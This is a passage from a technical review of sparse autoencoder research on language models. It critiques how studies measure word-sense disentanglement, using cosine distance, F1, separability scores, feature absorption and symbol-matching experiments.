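
Minegishi and colleagues rank the activation functions by F1, with ReLU first, then JumpReLU and then TopK. (One appendix caption puts JumpReLU first, but the tables contradict it.) Ranking by accuracy gives a different order. TopK with *k* = 384 has a lower F1 than JumpReLU-STE, but it classifies 67% of the pairs correctly, while JumpReLU-STE does no better than chance.

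The paper concludes from these results that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not guarantee better features. This may well be right, but the comparison is a weak test of it because the SAEs differ greatly in sparsity. The ReLU SAE had an L0 of 531, the two JumpReLU-STE SAEs had 729 and 831, and the TopK SAEs with *k* = 384 and *k* = 192 had 383 and 190. The SAE with 831 active features is not sparse in any useful sense, because the activation it represents has only 768 numbers.

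### Results for dictionary size, layer and component

Accuracy rose with dictionary size, at least at first:

| Features per activation dimension | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at layer 4 | 0.601 | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy at layer 6 | 0.498 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off at about 64 features per dimension. That fits the results at layer 4, but accuracy at layer 6 was still rising at 128. With 1,112 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.014, so the differences among the three largest dictionaries at layer 4 could easily be due to chance.

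The figures also conflict with those in the table of activation functions. The ReLU SAE with 32 features per dimension has an accuracy of 0.659 here, but its F1 and recall in that table imply an accuracy of 0.72. The two tables may describe different training runs, or one of them may contain an error.

The distance experiment used an SAE with 128 features per dimension at layer 4. An SAE of that kind got about 66% of the pairs right on the strongest-feature score, which is better than guessing but much weaker than the claim that the SAE "effectively disentangles different meanings" suggests.

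Minegishi and colleagues relied on specificity to compare layers. It rose from about layer 6 onwards, and they concluded that the model separates the senses of a word gradually as the text passes through its layers. But specificity also rises if the strongest feature becomes less stable, in which case recall should fall. For the ReLU SAE, recall did fall between layers 4 and 6, from 0.90 to 0.81, while the implied specificity rose from 0.53 to 0.65. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.72 to 0.73 by this calculation and from 0.659 to 0.637 in the table above.

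Other evidence casts doubt on a steady improvement with depth. According to Marques and colleagues, Scott and colleagues (2026) found that in GPT-2 small and two newer models, the two senses of an ambiguous word were most distinct in the middle layers and became more alike again by the last layers.

The comparison of components has the same problem. Minegishi and colleagues trained separate SAEs on three outputs of layer 4: the attention operation, the small network that follows it (the MLP), and the residual stream, which adds both to the layer's input. The attention SAE had much higher specificity but a lower F1 than the other two. They took this as evidence that attention helps distinguish senses. This is plausible because attention brings in context, but an SAE whose strongest feature changed easily for any reason would give the same pattern.

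### Publicly released SAEs

Minegishi and colleagues also tested SAEs that other researchers had trained on three language models:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Always answering "same" | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

The SAE for GPT-2 small does about as well as the best SAEs Minegishi and colleagues trained, so an SAE doesn't need to be trained on the Word-in-Context sentences to get a good strongest-feature score. The other two SAEs are barely better than guessing, and their F1 scores are lower than what always answering "same" would get. Even for GPT-2 small, the strongest feature was the same in 62% of different-sense pairs.

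These results don't show that Gemma 2 2B represents senses less clearly than GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. The SAEs come from different layers, and the name of the Pythia release suggests its SAEs were trained on attention outputs. The test words were also chosen because each is a single token in GPT-2, and the other models may split some of them into several tokens.

### Random and dense autoencoders

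Minegishi and colleagues warn against using specificity alone, using the example of an SAE whose strongest feature is random. They miscalculate the chance that two texts have the same strongest feature as about 3 in a billion, which is one divided by the number of possible pairs of different features. The first text can have any feature and the second has to match it, so with 24,576 equally likely features the chance is 1 in 24,576, or about 0.00004. The corrected specificity is 0.99996 and the recall is 0.00004. Accuracy is still 0.5, and the conclusion is the same.

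In practice, some features are the strongest on more texts than others. If feature *i* is strongest on a share pᵢ of texts, the chance that two unrelated texts match, meaning they have the same strongest feature, is Σpᵢ². If one feature is strongest on half of all texts, this chance is at least 0.25. Researchers can estimate it by pairing sentences at random and calculating the share of pairs that match.

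The same warning applies to Polysemous Distinction, the distance on different-sense pairs alone. Random sparse codes score high on it because they lie close to the maximum distance from each other whatever the words mean. Unlike specificity, it uses the whole code rather than only the strongest feature. If each code is reduced to that feature, with its strength set to 1, the cosine distance between two codes is 0 if the features match and 1 if they differ, so the average distance over the different-sense pairs is exactly the specificity.

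The SAE's lead over the dense autoencoder, which was trained without the L1 penalty, was largest on recall. This suggests that sparsity makes the strongest feature more consistent across uses of a word in the same sense. The paper never tests the original activations on both kinds of pair, so this result does not show that the SAE separates word senses better than they do.

### The limits of one top feature

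If the strongest feature is unrelated to the word's meaning, a possibility that Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge, the score can miss a difference in sense that the SAE represents well. Suppose the code for "space" always has a word-form feature of strength 5, along with a feature of strength 3 for whichever sense applies:

- outer space: (5, 3, 0)
- a gap: (5, 0, 3)

The strongest feature is always the word-form feature, so the SAE fails on every different-sense pair. The cosine distance between the whole codes, however, is 0.26 for different senses and 0 for the same sense, which gives an AUC of 1.

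The score can also register a difference between nearly identical codes. For example, (5.0, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.0) have different strongest features but a cosine distance of only 0.0002.

The public SAE for GPT-2 small has high recall and low specificity, possibly because the strongest feature often ignores the word's sense. Ait Hou and Hwa found features that ignore sense in other SAEs for the same model but did not check how often they were the strongest, so this explanation remains a guess.

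Looking only at the largest entry would be even less informative for raw activations, where a few dominant dimensions could be the largest whatever the word means. A fair comparison between activations and codes needs a score that works in both spaces, such as the AUC of the cosine distance. Minegishi and colleagues could already calculate this, because they have 1,112 labelled pairs, with an activation and a sparse code for each text.

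## Is being far apart the same as being disentangled?

The third premise, that senses lying farther apart are better disentangled, does not always hold. Two senses can be far apart without each having its own features, or close together and still have them.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

- **The sense is recoverable.** Some rule, however complicated, identifies the sense from the vector.
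- **The sense is linearly recoverable.** A weighted sum of the vector's entries, compared with a cut-off, identifies the sense.
- **The senses lie far apart.** Uses with different senses have a large cosine distance.
- **Each sense has its own coordinate.** One entry of the vector shows whether that sense applies.

Large distances between senses do not even guarantee that a linear rule can separate them. Suppose the uses of a word in sense A have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in sense B have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every pair of uses with different senses has a cosine distance of 1. The product of the two entries identifies the sense, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. No weighted sum of the entries can separate the senses, and neither entry alone gives any information about the sense.

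A linear rule can also exist when no single coordinate is enough. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on records of chess games, where the position on the board is known exactly. Linear classifiers trained on the transformer's activations scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying properties of the board. The best SAE scored 0.48 when each property had to be identified from a single feature. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11, so the SAEs had captured some of what the chess model learned, but no single feature captured much of the rest.

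### Definitions of disentanglement

Researchers have no agreed definition of disentanglement, as Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) give the usual starting point in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The data vary in a few underlying factors, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture, and a change in one factor should change only one coordinate of the representation.

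*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) reviews three properties that later definitions often require, none of which involves distance. Each coordinate captures at most one factor (modularity), each factor is captured by only one coordinate (compactness), and the representation keeps all the information about the factors (explicitness).

These definitions need adjusting for word senses. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so a word with two senses normally needs two features, and a change of sense turns one off and the other on.

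Senses also go together with topics. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow, so even an ideal coordinate for shape contains some information about colour. They require instead that a coordinate reveal nothing more about the other factors once its own factor is known. For a feature that represents the outer-space sense, the condition is

I(feature; topic | sense) = 0

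where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The feature may be more active in texts about rockets than in texts about dentistry. But among sentences where "space" means the region beyond the Earth, its strength should not depend on whether the topic is rockets or galaxies.

### Rotated codes

Suppose an SAE gives "space" the code (1, 0) when it means the region beyond the Earth and (0, 1) when it means a gap. Each sense has its own coordinate, and the distance between the codes is 1. Now rotate both codes by 45 degrees:

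(1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71)

(0, 1) → (−0.71, 0.71)

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the distance is still 1, but both coordinates are now active for both senses. For codes of any size, applying the same rotation to every code leaves all the cosine distances unchanged, along with any average, histogram or AUC calculated from them.

The sign of the first entry still identifies the sense when there are only two codes, but not when a second property varies independently. In this table, the first entry of the original code represents the sense and the second represents whether the text is formal.

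| Sense of "space" | Style | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the Earth | Formal | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Beyond the Earth | Informal | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Gap | Formal | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Gap | Informal | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

After the rotation, each entry is 0 for one text of each sense, so neither entry alone always identifies the sense. Their sum still does, since it is 1.41 for the region beyond the Earth and −1.41 for a gap. The sense is therefore still linearly recoverable, but it no longer has its own coordinate.

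How much this matters depends on the definition of disentangled. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) defines a representation as disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can predict the factors from it, ideally using only a few entries. The rotated codes above nearly meet this standard, since two entries are enough. But in a dictionary of 98,304 features, a typical rotation would spread each sense over nearly all the entries.

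No SAE would produce these rotated codes, because a typical rotation creates negative entries and removes most of the zeros. This is a real argument for SAEs, but it is based on sparsity, not distance.

Locatello and colleagues proved that if the underlying factors are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them all into every coordinate of a representation without changing the distribution of the data. A method that sees only unlabelled data can't tell the mixed version from the separate one unless it assumes something about the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and could not reliably pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.

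In theory, sparsity can be a strong enough assumption to single out one dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds each activation from at most K directions in a fixed set, and that the combinations are varied enough. They prove that any other dictionary of the same size or smaller that reconstructs every activation exactly must use more than K features for some of them. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2K for some.

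Real SAEs only approximate the activations, and training may not find the right dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions. TopK SAEs found 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the result depends heavily on the design.

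### Separate features at a small distance

The converse also fails. Suppose "space" always activates a word-form feature with strength 3, along with a feature of strength 1 for whichever sense applies:

- beyond the Earth: (3, 1, 0)
- a gap: (3, 0, 1)

Every feature is monosemantic, and each sense has its own feature. But the dot product of the two codes is 9 and each code has length √10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9 and their cosine distance is only 0.1.

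In general, if the word-form feature has strength *w* and the sense features have strength *s*, the distance is

s² / (w² + s²)

Reducing *w* from 3 to 1 raises the distance to 0.5, and removing the word-form feature raises it to 1. The sense features are the same throughout, so the distance can change a lot while the senses stay equally well disentangled, even if the decoder directions have fixed lengths. Strong word-form features are quite plausible, since GPT-2 starts every use of "space" from the same vector.

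### What an encoder can and can't change

Because the code depends only on the activation, encoding can't add information about the sense:

I(sense; code) ≤ I(sense; activation)

Any classifier that identifies word senses from SAE codes works equally well on activations if it runs the encoder first. An imperfect SAE may lose some of the information about senses.

But an encoder can make information easier to read. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) treat this as the purpose of learning a representation. A word's sense is often fairly easy to read already. In Ait Hou and Hwa's tests, classifiers trained on selected GPT-2 neurons told senses apart with 91% accuracy.

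Shi and colleagues give an example where the improvement is large. Two unrelated properties are each either present (1) or absent (0), and a network stores both in one number:

h = (first property) − (second property)

The best linear rule explains only half of the variance in each property, however rare the properties are. An encoder with two features, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), can do better. ReLU(h) is active when only the first property is present, and ReLU(−h) is active when only the second is. The encoder fails only when both properties are present and cancel out. If each is present 1% of the time, the features explain about 99% of the variance.

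The encoder clearly succeeds in giving each property its own feature, but the cosine distance between h = 1 and h = −1 falls from 2 to 1, as it does for any opposite pair of features.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, separate features for algebra and geometry might replace a feature for mathematics. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the narrow features as dividing up the broad feature's inputs with little overlap, since an input in the overlap would activate several features and make its code less sparse.

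Feature splitting increases the distance between uses that share a sense. Suppose each use of "space" activates a word-form feature and a sense feature, both with strength 1. The outer-space feature then splits into one for spaceflight and one for astronomy. The same-sense pair in this table has one text about spaceflight and one about astronomy.

| Dictionary | Same-sense distance | Different-sense distance |
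|---|---|---|
| One feature for the outer-space sense | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate features for spaceflight and astronomy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the split, the distance can't distinguish this same-sense pair from a different-sense pair. If the word-form feature also splits, for instance by capitalization, some different-sense pairs will have a distance of 1.

The dictionary may still be usable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with "L" and another for tokens that start with "l". They do not consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to identify and the distinction is useful for some purposes. Similarly, in the "space" example, adding the strengths of the spaceflight and astronomy features recovers the sense.

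### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues identified a more harmful form of splitting, which they call feature absorption. It occurs when a specific property always comes with a general one. For example, every token "short" starts with "s", so an accurate code would activate one feature for the word and another for the letter. The SAE can instead add the letter's direction to the decoder direction for "short" and leave the letter feature inactive on that word. This makes the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse.

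They demonstrated this with artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions, each representing one property. When the properties occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then made one property occur only together with a more common one. The SAE's feature for the common property stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, and the feature for the rarer property pointed along the sum of both directions.

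Absorption has a large effect on cosine distance. Suppose an SAE has one feature for the outer-space sense and another for astronauts in space. For two sentences about outer space, only one of which mentions astronauts, the codes should be (1, 0) and (1, 1), at a distance of 0.29. After absorption they are (1, 0) and (0, 1.41), at a distance of 1. The sense feature is now inactive in the second sentence even though the sense applies, and someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature most strongly would not notice.

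If a sense feature absorbs the word-form feature instead, the distance between different senses also rises, from 0.5 to 1 when all features have strength 1.

Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on real language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that identified tokens starting with "s" with an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead and contained some of the "starts with s" direction. When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answers about the word's first letter.

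They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark of seven SAE designs, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction in all seven but worsened absorption in six.

Chanin and colleagues tested first letters rather than word senses, so the absorption rate for senses could be different. The rate is also hard to guess for the SAE in the distance experiment. Its 98,304 features make absorption more likely, but it probably has hundreds of active features per token, which makes absorption less likely.

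*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a training objective that encourages sparsity on each activation separately and doesn't reward the SAE for using the same features on similar inputs. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute these problems to using one encoder for all inputs, and also find that more sparsity usually makes them worse.

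### Features that do follow senses

There is also good evidence that better dictionaries can give separate senses their own features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. An SAE with about 4,000 features used the same feature for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for these meanings.

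The results also suggest that splitting is less of a problem than it seems. About 70% of the feature directions in the SAEs with about 4,000 features had a close match in every larger SAE. A feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs but recovered in the largest ones. This drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so excessive sparsity may have caused it. Since the vectors represent whole texts, the "transform" features could reflect topic as much as word meaning.

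In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) found that an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 large had one feature for the token "too", whether it meant "excessively" or "also". Levinson then trained a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the decoder directions of the first, and penalised directions that were easy to rebuild. With this penalty, one feature responded to uses like "it was too hot" and another to uses like "me too".

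The separation is incomplete, though. The activity of the two new features correlated with that of the old one at 0.71 and 0.80. If all the correlations come from the same tokens, the new features must also correlate with each other at 0.14 or more, so they must sometimes be active together.

Neither study measured cosine distances between codes, but replacing a shared feature with separate ones would normally increase them. We'd therefore expect a larger distance from either a better dictionary or absorption, so we can't tell from the distance which one has occurred.

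### A score for single coordinates

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined coordinates one at a time, using labelled categories ("concepts") such as parts of speech or news topics. The models were Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

They first listed the 80 coordinates with the highest average strength for each concept. For the four parts of speech, about 38% of the coordinates listed for Gemma's activations were on all four lists, compared with about 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. The comparison isn't quite even, since 80 coordinates are 3.5% of the activation's 2,304 but only 0.5% of the SAE's. A coordinate that is large on every token would also appear on all four lists, even if it had nothing to do with parts of speech.

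A shared coordinate can still distinguish concepts if its strength differs between them, so Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the full distributions of strengths. Let fᵢ be a coordinate's distribution on concept *i*, and M the average of these distributions over all *k* concepts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The coordinate's score is

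√(JSD / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, a feature that is either on or off, and is on for 80% of nouns and 20% of verbs, scores 0.53. Multiplying a feature's strength by a constant doesn't change its score, which is an advantage over cosine distance.

The score for a whole representation is the average over its coordinates. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

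| Representation | L0 | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
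| SAE, 65,000 features | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scored higher than the activations on every dataset. The same was true for the DeepSeek model, where the score for parts of speech rose from 0.367 to 0.597.

However, averaging over coordinates can give a mixed code a higher score. Before the rotation in the earlier table, the first coordinate scores 1 for sense and the second scores 0, for an average of 0.5. After the rotation, both score 0.71, so the average is higher even though neither coordinate represents sense alone. In a well-disentangled dictionary, most features should be unrelated to parts of speech and score close to 0.

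Locatello and colleagues describe the mutual information gap, a score that avoids this. It measures how much more information the most informative coordinate gives about a factor than the second most informative. The gap is 1 for the original codes and 0 for the rotated ones. The score would need adapting for SAEs, because if each of a word's two senses has its own feature, either feature alone identifies the sense and the gap is again 0.

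### Features active for only one concept

Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any coordinate whose activations all belong to one concept. That is reasonable for a feature that responds to most verbs and nothing else. But the score doesn't depend on how often the feature is active, so a feature that is active on only one verb in the dataset also scores 1.

The formula and the rule can give very different scores. Consider a feature that is active on 1% of nouns and never on the other three parts of speech. If the distributions include the tokens where the feature is inactive, the formula gives a score of 0.05, but the rule gives 1.

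A rare feature can also satisfy the rule by chance. If four concepts are equally common and a feature unrelated to them is active on *n* tokens, the probability that all *n* belong to the same concept is 4^(1−n). This is 100% for one token, 25% for two and about 6% for three. This can't happen with raw activations, because their coordinates are active on practically every token.

We can estimate how many such features would explain the whole result. Suppose the other features separated parts of speech no better than raw activations do, with an average score of 0.343. The SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 116 would then reach its score of 0.539 if 30% of its features scored 1 under the rule. The SAE with 65,000 features and an L0 of 93 would need 39% to reach 0.600.

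It is unclear whether the shares are really that high. With an L0 of 93, the average feature in the larger SAE is active on about 0.14% of tokens, or roughly 140 in a sample of 100,000. That is far too many for chance to matter, but features vary widely in how often they are active, and some may be active on only a few tokens. At each dictionary size in the table, the sparser SAE scored higher on all five datasets. Better separation could explain this, but so could a larger number of rarely active features.

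In their concept-removal experiments, Fereidouni and colleagues excluded features that were active on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples, but they don't describe a similar filter for the score. Recalculating the score with this filter would show how much it affects the result.

Even a high-scoring feature may respond to more than one thing. Fereidouni and colleagues examined one such feature in each of two SAEs, using news stories that mixed topics. On a business story about Microsoft and Dell selling software to the US Air Force, the activation strengths were within the normal range for business but shifted towards the range for technology. The researchers describe these features as still polysemantic. The story may instead belong partly to both topics, in which case the problem is its single label.

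### Removing a concept

If a concept has its own features, we should be able to suppress it without affecting other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues tested this by changing coordinates just before the model's output. They measured how much accuracy fell on the target concept and subtracted the average fall on the other concepts, so a higher result means more selective removal.

They compared several methods, including these three:

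- APP, their own method, weakens a coordinate more when its current strength is typical of the target concept and not of others.
- AURA weakens each coordinate by a fixed factor, based on how well it identifies the concept.
- Full masking sets the coordinates that are most active on the concept to zero.

These are the results for parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Activations | SAE with 65,000 features, L0 of 93 |
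|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.224 | 0.302 |
| AURA | 0.063 | 0.406 |
| Full masking | 0.115 | 0 |

APP was more selective with SAE features than with activations in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AURA was in all 40. The comparisons covered five datasets, four SAEs and two measures (accuracy and the model's confidence). These results are the study's strongest evidence for SAEs because they don't depend on the scoring rule and they exclude rarely active features.

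Full masking was more selective with SAE features in only 19 of the 40. In the example above, it reduced accuracy by 0.676 on the target part of speech and by the same amount on the others. If each part of speech had its own features, setting them to zero should have removed it without affecting the others. The most active features were evidently shared between parts of speech. But full masking selects features by their average strength, so it may have missed more specific ones.

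The separability score also predicted how selective the removal would be, with a correlation of 0.77 for the average of the partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. Both correlations pool activations and SAEs from the two models. SAEs tend to score higher than activations on separability and also allow more selective removal, so this difference could account for much of the correlation. Computing the correlation among SAEs alone would better test whether the score can identify the more useful dictionary.

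## Do codes that lie farther apart work better?

The fourth premise is that people understand a model better with disentangled codes than with activations. Researchers rarely test this on people. They usually check whether codes make a task easier, whether a language model can describe the features, or whether changing a feature changes the model's output as expected.

### Matching symbols by cosine

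In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to find equivalent symbols in different systems. In one task, they had to match the class "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another. In others, they matched terms from vocabularies in different languages, or mathematical statements written for different proof-checking programs.

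For each symbol, they gave a language model some context from the symbol's system, followed by the symbol. They recorded the activations at the symbol's tokens, turned each one into a sparse code, and averaged the codes. They then ranked the candidates in the other system by cosine similarity. The main model was Gemma 2 9B, with a ready-made SAE of 131,072 features and an L0 of 114.

The usual score was the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right candidate comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/5 if it comes fifth, and the final score is the average over all queries. Like the AUC, this score depends only on the order of the candidates, so stretching all the distances does not raise it.

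Plain SAE codes did worse than the same model's activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and led by at most 0.012 in the other three. The cause seems to be features that are active on almost everything. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", was active on 99% of tokens in a large text collection. Yang and colleagues examined 2,315 pairs that their final method matched correctly, and in 99% of them this feature was among the five largest contributors to the cosine between the plain codes.

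### Weighting features by rarity

Yang and colleagues fixed this with a method from text search, where a rare word shared by two documents counts for more than a common one. They multiplied each feature's strength by

weight = max(0, log(N / (1 + n)))

where N is the number of symbols in a reference collection and n is the number on which the feature is active. With 1,000 symbols and natural logarithms, a feature active on all of them gets a weight of 0, one active on 499 gets 0.69, and one active on 9 gets 4.6.

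In this invented example, one feature is active on every symbol, a second is for railways and a third is for engines. The railway and engine features have equal weights.

| Symbol | Strengths (common, railways, engines) | Plain cosine with query | Weighted cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: train station | (10, 2, 0) | – | – |
| Railway station | (4, 3, 0) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Car engine | (10, 0, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

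Without the weights, the car engine ranks first because its common feature is as strong as the query's.

Weighted codes beat activations on every task with Gemma 2 9B, and in 13 of 14 results with Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the matches easier to explain, because the cosine is a sum with one term per feature. For example, the correct match for the Chinese term for "fee" was "fee for conference". It ranked 13th with activations, 40th with plain codes and 1st with weighted codes. With weighted codes, a feature labelled "fees and payment structures" accounted for 88% of the cosine.

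Some of the explanations are less helpful. The Chinese term for "has first name" matched "has name" instead of its exact counterpart, and the feature that contributed most to the cosine was labeled "variable names in programming code". A language model wrote these labels, and a label can be misleading even when the match is plausible.

### Russian terms and mathematical statements

This table shows the mean reciprocal rank on three tasks with Gemma 2 9B. The first task is to match 246 Russian terms from vocabularies about conferences with English terms. The other two are to match statements written for the proof assistant Lean 4 with their versions in Metamath and HOL Light. The random dictionary has as many features as the SAE and nearly the same average L0.

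| Representation | Russian to English | Lean to Metamath | Lean to HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or characters in the text, no model | 0.234 | 0.615 | 0.741 |
| Activations | 0.644 | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| Activations, first principal component removed | 0.751 | 0.151 | 0.531 |
| Activations, standardised | 0.713 | 0.257 | 0.707 |
| Activations, whitened | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.786 |
| Plain SAE codes | 0.252 | 0.095 | 0.493 |
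| Plain random codes | 0.448 | 0.156 | 0.484 |
| Weighted random codes | 0.542 | 0.146 | 0.349 |
| Weighted SAE codes | 0.765 | 0.661 | 0.898 |

On the Russian task, plain SAE codes scored far below the activations and even below plain random codes. Weighting the SAE codes raised their score from 0.252 to 0.765, which is 0.121 above the activations. The right English term came first for 66% of queries with the weighted codes and for 55% with the activations.

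Most of that advantage disappears after a simple correction to the activations. Subtracting the mean and removing the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most, raised the activations' score to 0.751. The remaining gap of 0.014 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.017 to 0.045. With Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected activations scored higher than the weighted codes, at 0.751 against 0.726.

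The weights also depend on the data used to calculate them. Yang and colleagues counted how often each feature was active on the symbols being matched. When they took the frequencies from general text instead, the Russian score fell to 0.699, below the score for the corrected activations.

The mathematical tasks give much stronger evidence for learned features. Weighted codes scored 0.661 on Metamath and 0.898 on HOL Light, compared with 0.465 and 0.786 for the best correction to the activations. Yang and colleagues also applied rarity weights to the activations, treating the 114 largest standardised entries of each vector as active. This scored 0.251 and 0.706, almost the same as standardising alone. Rarity weights therefore seem to work only when coordinates stand for something fairly specific, as the SAE's features do, unlike most entries of the activations.

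Even here, a method that uses no language model came close on one task. It compares the words in the statements, giving rare words more weight, and scored 0.615 on Metamath. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically for search, scored about 0.97 on both tasks, although it may have memorised some of the statements during training.

The random dictionary could be a fairer control. It had no offsets and used one threshold for all its features, whereas the SAE had learned offsets and a separate threshold for each feature. The two had similar average L0 values on a sample of tokens, but the median token activated only 50 random features. Centring the activations first might have helped the random dictionary. But it scored below the unmodified activations on every task, and on the mathematical tasks its gap to the SAE is too large for the lack of centring to be a likely explanation.

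Yang and colleagues also estimated the whitening from the symbols being matched. Some tasks have only a few hundred symbols, while each activation has 3,584 dimensions. They used a statistical correction for small samples, but whitening estimated from a large collection of text might do better. Whitening was the best method on the two database tasks, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance.

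### What carries over to word senses

Yang and colleagues tested symbol matching, in which a method has to recognise that two names have the same meaning. A feature for "fee" helps to match two terms for a fee. The sense test instead has to distinguish different meanings of one word, and a feature that responds to every use of "space" makes the senses of that word look more alike.

Rarity weights could therefore make the two senses harder to separate in the sense test. In a collection of many different words, a feature for "space" is rare and gets a large weight, which reduces the distance between the two senses. Counting rarity only across uses of "space" would solve that problem, because the feature would be active on every use and get a weight of 0. But it would create another problem by giving the largest weights to features that are active in only one sentence.

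Suppose there are 100 uses of "space", 50 in each sense. Each use activates its sense feature and one feature unique to its sentence, both with strength 1. The sense feature gets a weight of log(100/51) ≈ 0.67 and the unique feature gets log(100/2) ≈ 3.9. For two uses in the same sense, the weights reduce the cosine from 0.5 to

0.67² / (0.67² + 3.9²) ≈ 0.03

The weights therefore raise the same-sense distance from 0.50 to 0.97 and leave the different-sense distance at 1. This increases the average distance but shrinks the gap between the two from 0.50 to 0.03.

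The warning about plain codes does carry over. A dictionary can contain useful features and still give poor cosines, because a few strong, common features dominate the calculation. These features may reflect something real, such as the token position that Sun and colleagues found, but they don't help identify the right match.

Yang and colleagues don't report average distances, so their results can't show directly whether codes that lie farther apart work better. Removing features that all symbols share normally moves unrelated symbols apart, and with the SAE, matching also improved. With the random dictionary, the same weights lowered the HOL Light score from 0.484 to 0.349. Spreading codes out seems to help only when the remaining features are relevant to the task.

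### SAEs with random parts

Yang and colleagues compared learned features with a dictionary that had no training at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE needs to be learned for it to do well on standard tests. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, but the encoder can learn.
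- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random detectors, but the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

On each measure, the best restricted version scored close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The best version was not the same for all three measures. The table gives the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160.

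| SAE | Variance explained | Concept from one feature | Concept from five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to move by about 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, training can reach

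0.8r + 0.6u

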